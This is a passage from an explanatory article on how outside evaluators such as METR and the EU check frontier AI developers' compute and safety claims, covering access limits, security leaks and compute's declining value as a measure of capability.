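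Anthropic also controlled the scope of METR's assessment. It could refuse individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute for one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. METR didn't verify the allocation, so the public has only Anthropic's own figures.

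METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, but it can't do this kind of research without the company's cooperation. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

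Those ties haven't prevented criticism. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion, and some of METR's November findings were also unwelcome. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would monitor the company's metrics, including compute allocation, but Anthropic would still grant their access.

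The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over records, so it doesn't need an invitation. Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle, because the EU's compute reports are already confidential and the Commission can check a figure without publishing the evidence. The public would have to trust the Commission, as it now has to trust METR.

### Cost, leaks and a weakening threshold

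METR spent roughly half a person-year examining one company. It was investigating much more than total compute, but the AI Office's small evaluation team would still struggle to examine every large model this closely. Inspectors could instead concentrate on borderline models and on companies that have large clusters but have declared no runs.

Leaks are a more serious objection. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An estimator that held records from every major developer would be a more valuable target. A basic count requires only the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation, which inspectors could read on the developer's premises. Repeating part of a run gives stronger evidence but requires the code, the data and a copy of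 the model, which developers most want to protect.

Better estimates can't answer the objection that compute has become a weaker guide to capability. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training, the first stage of training, made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. At that time, more pre-training compute reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training in reasoning after pre-training. Google has an interest in how governments regulate compute, but Erben and colleagues describe the same trend.

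METR's assessment also supports this. The team was confident that Anthropic's models were improving faster for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. A new model just below the threshold may be more capable than an older one well above it, however accurately someone counts the operations.

Erben and colleagues would keep compute as a first filter for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Moderate errors are acceptable in a filter, especially as the Commission can also classify smaller models by their capabilities, so expensive checks on every report would be hard to justify. The case for such checks would be stronger under an international agreement that limited training runs directly. A developer that exceeded the limit would then be in breach whatever its model could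 do, and the other parties would want more than the developer's own figure.
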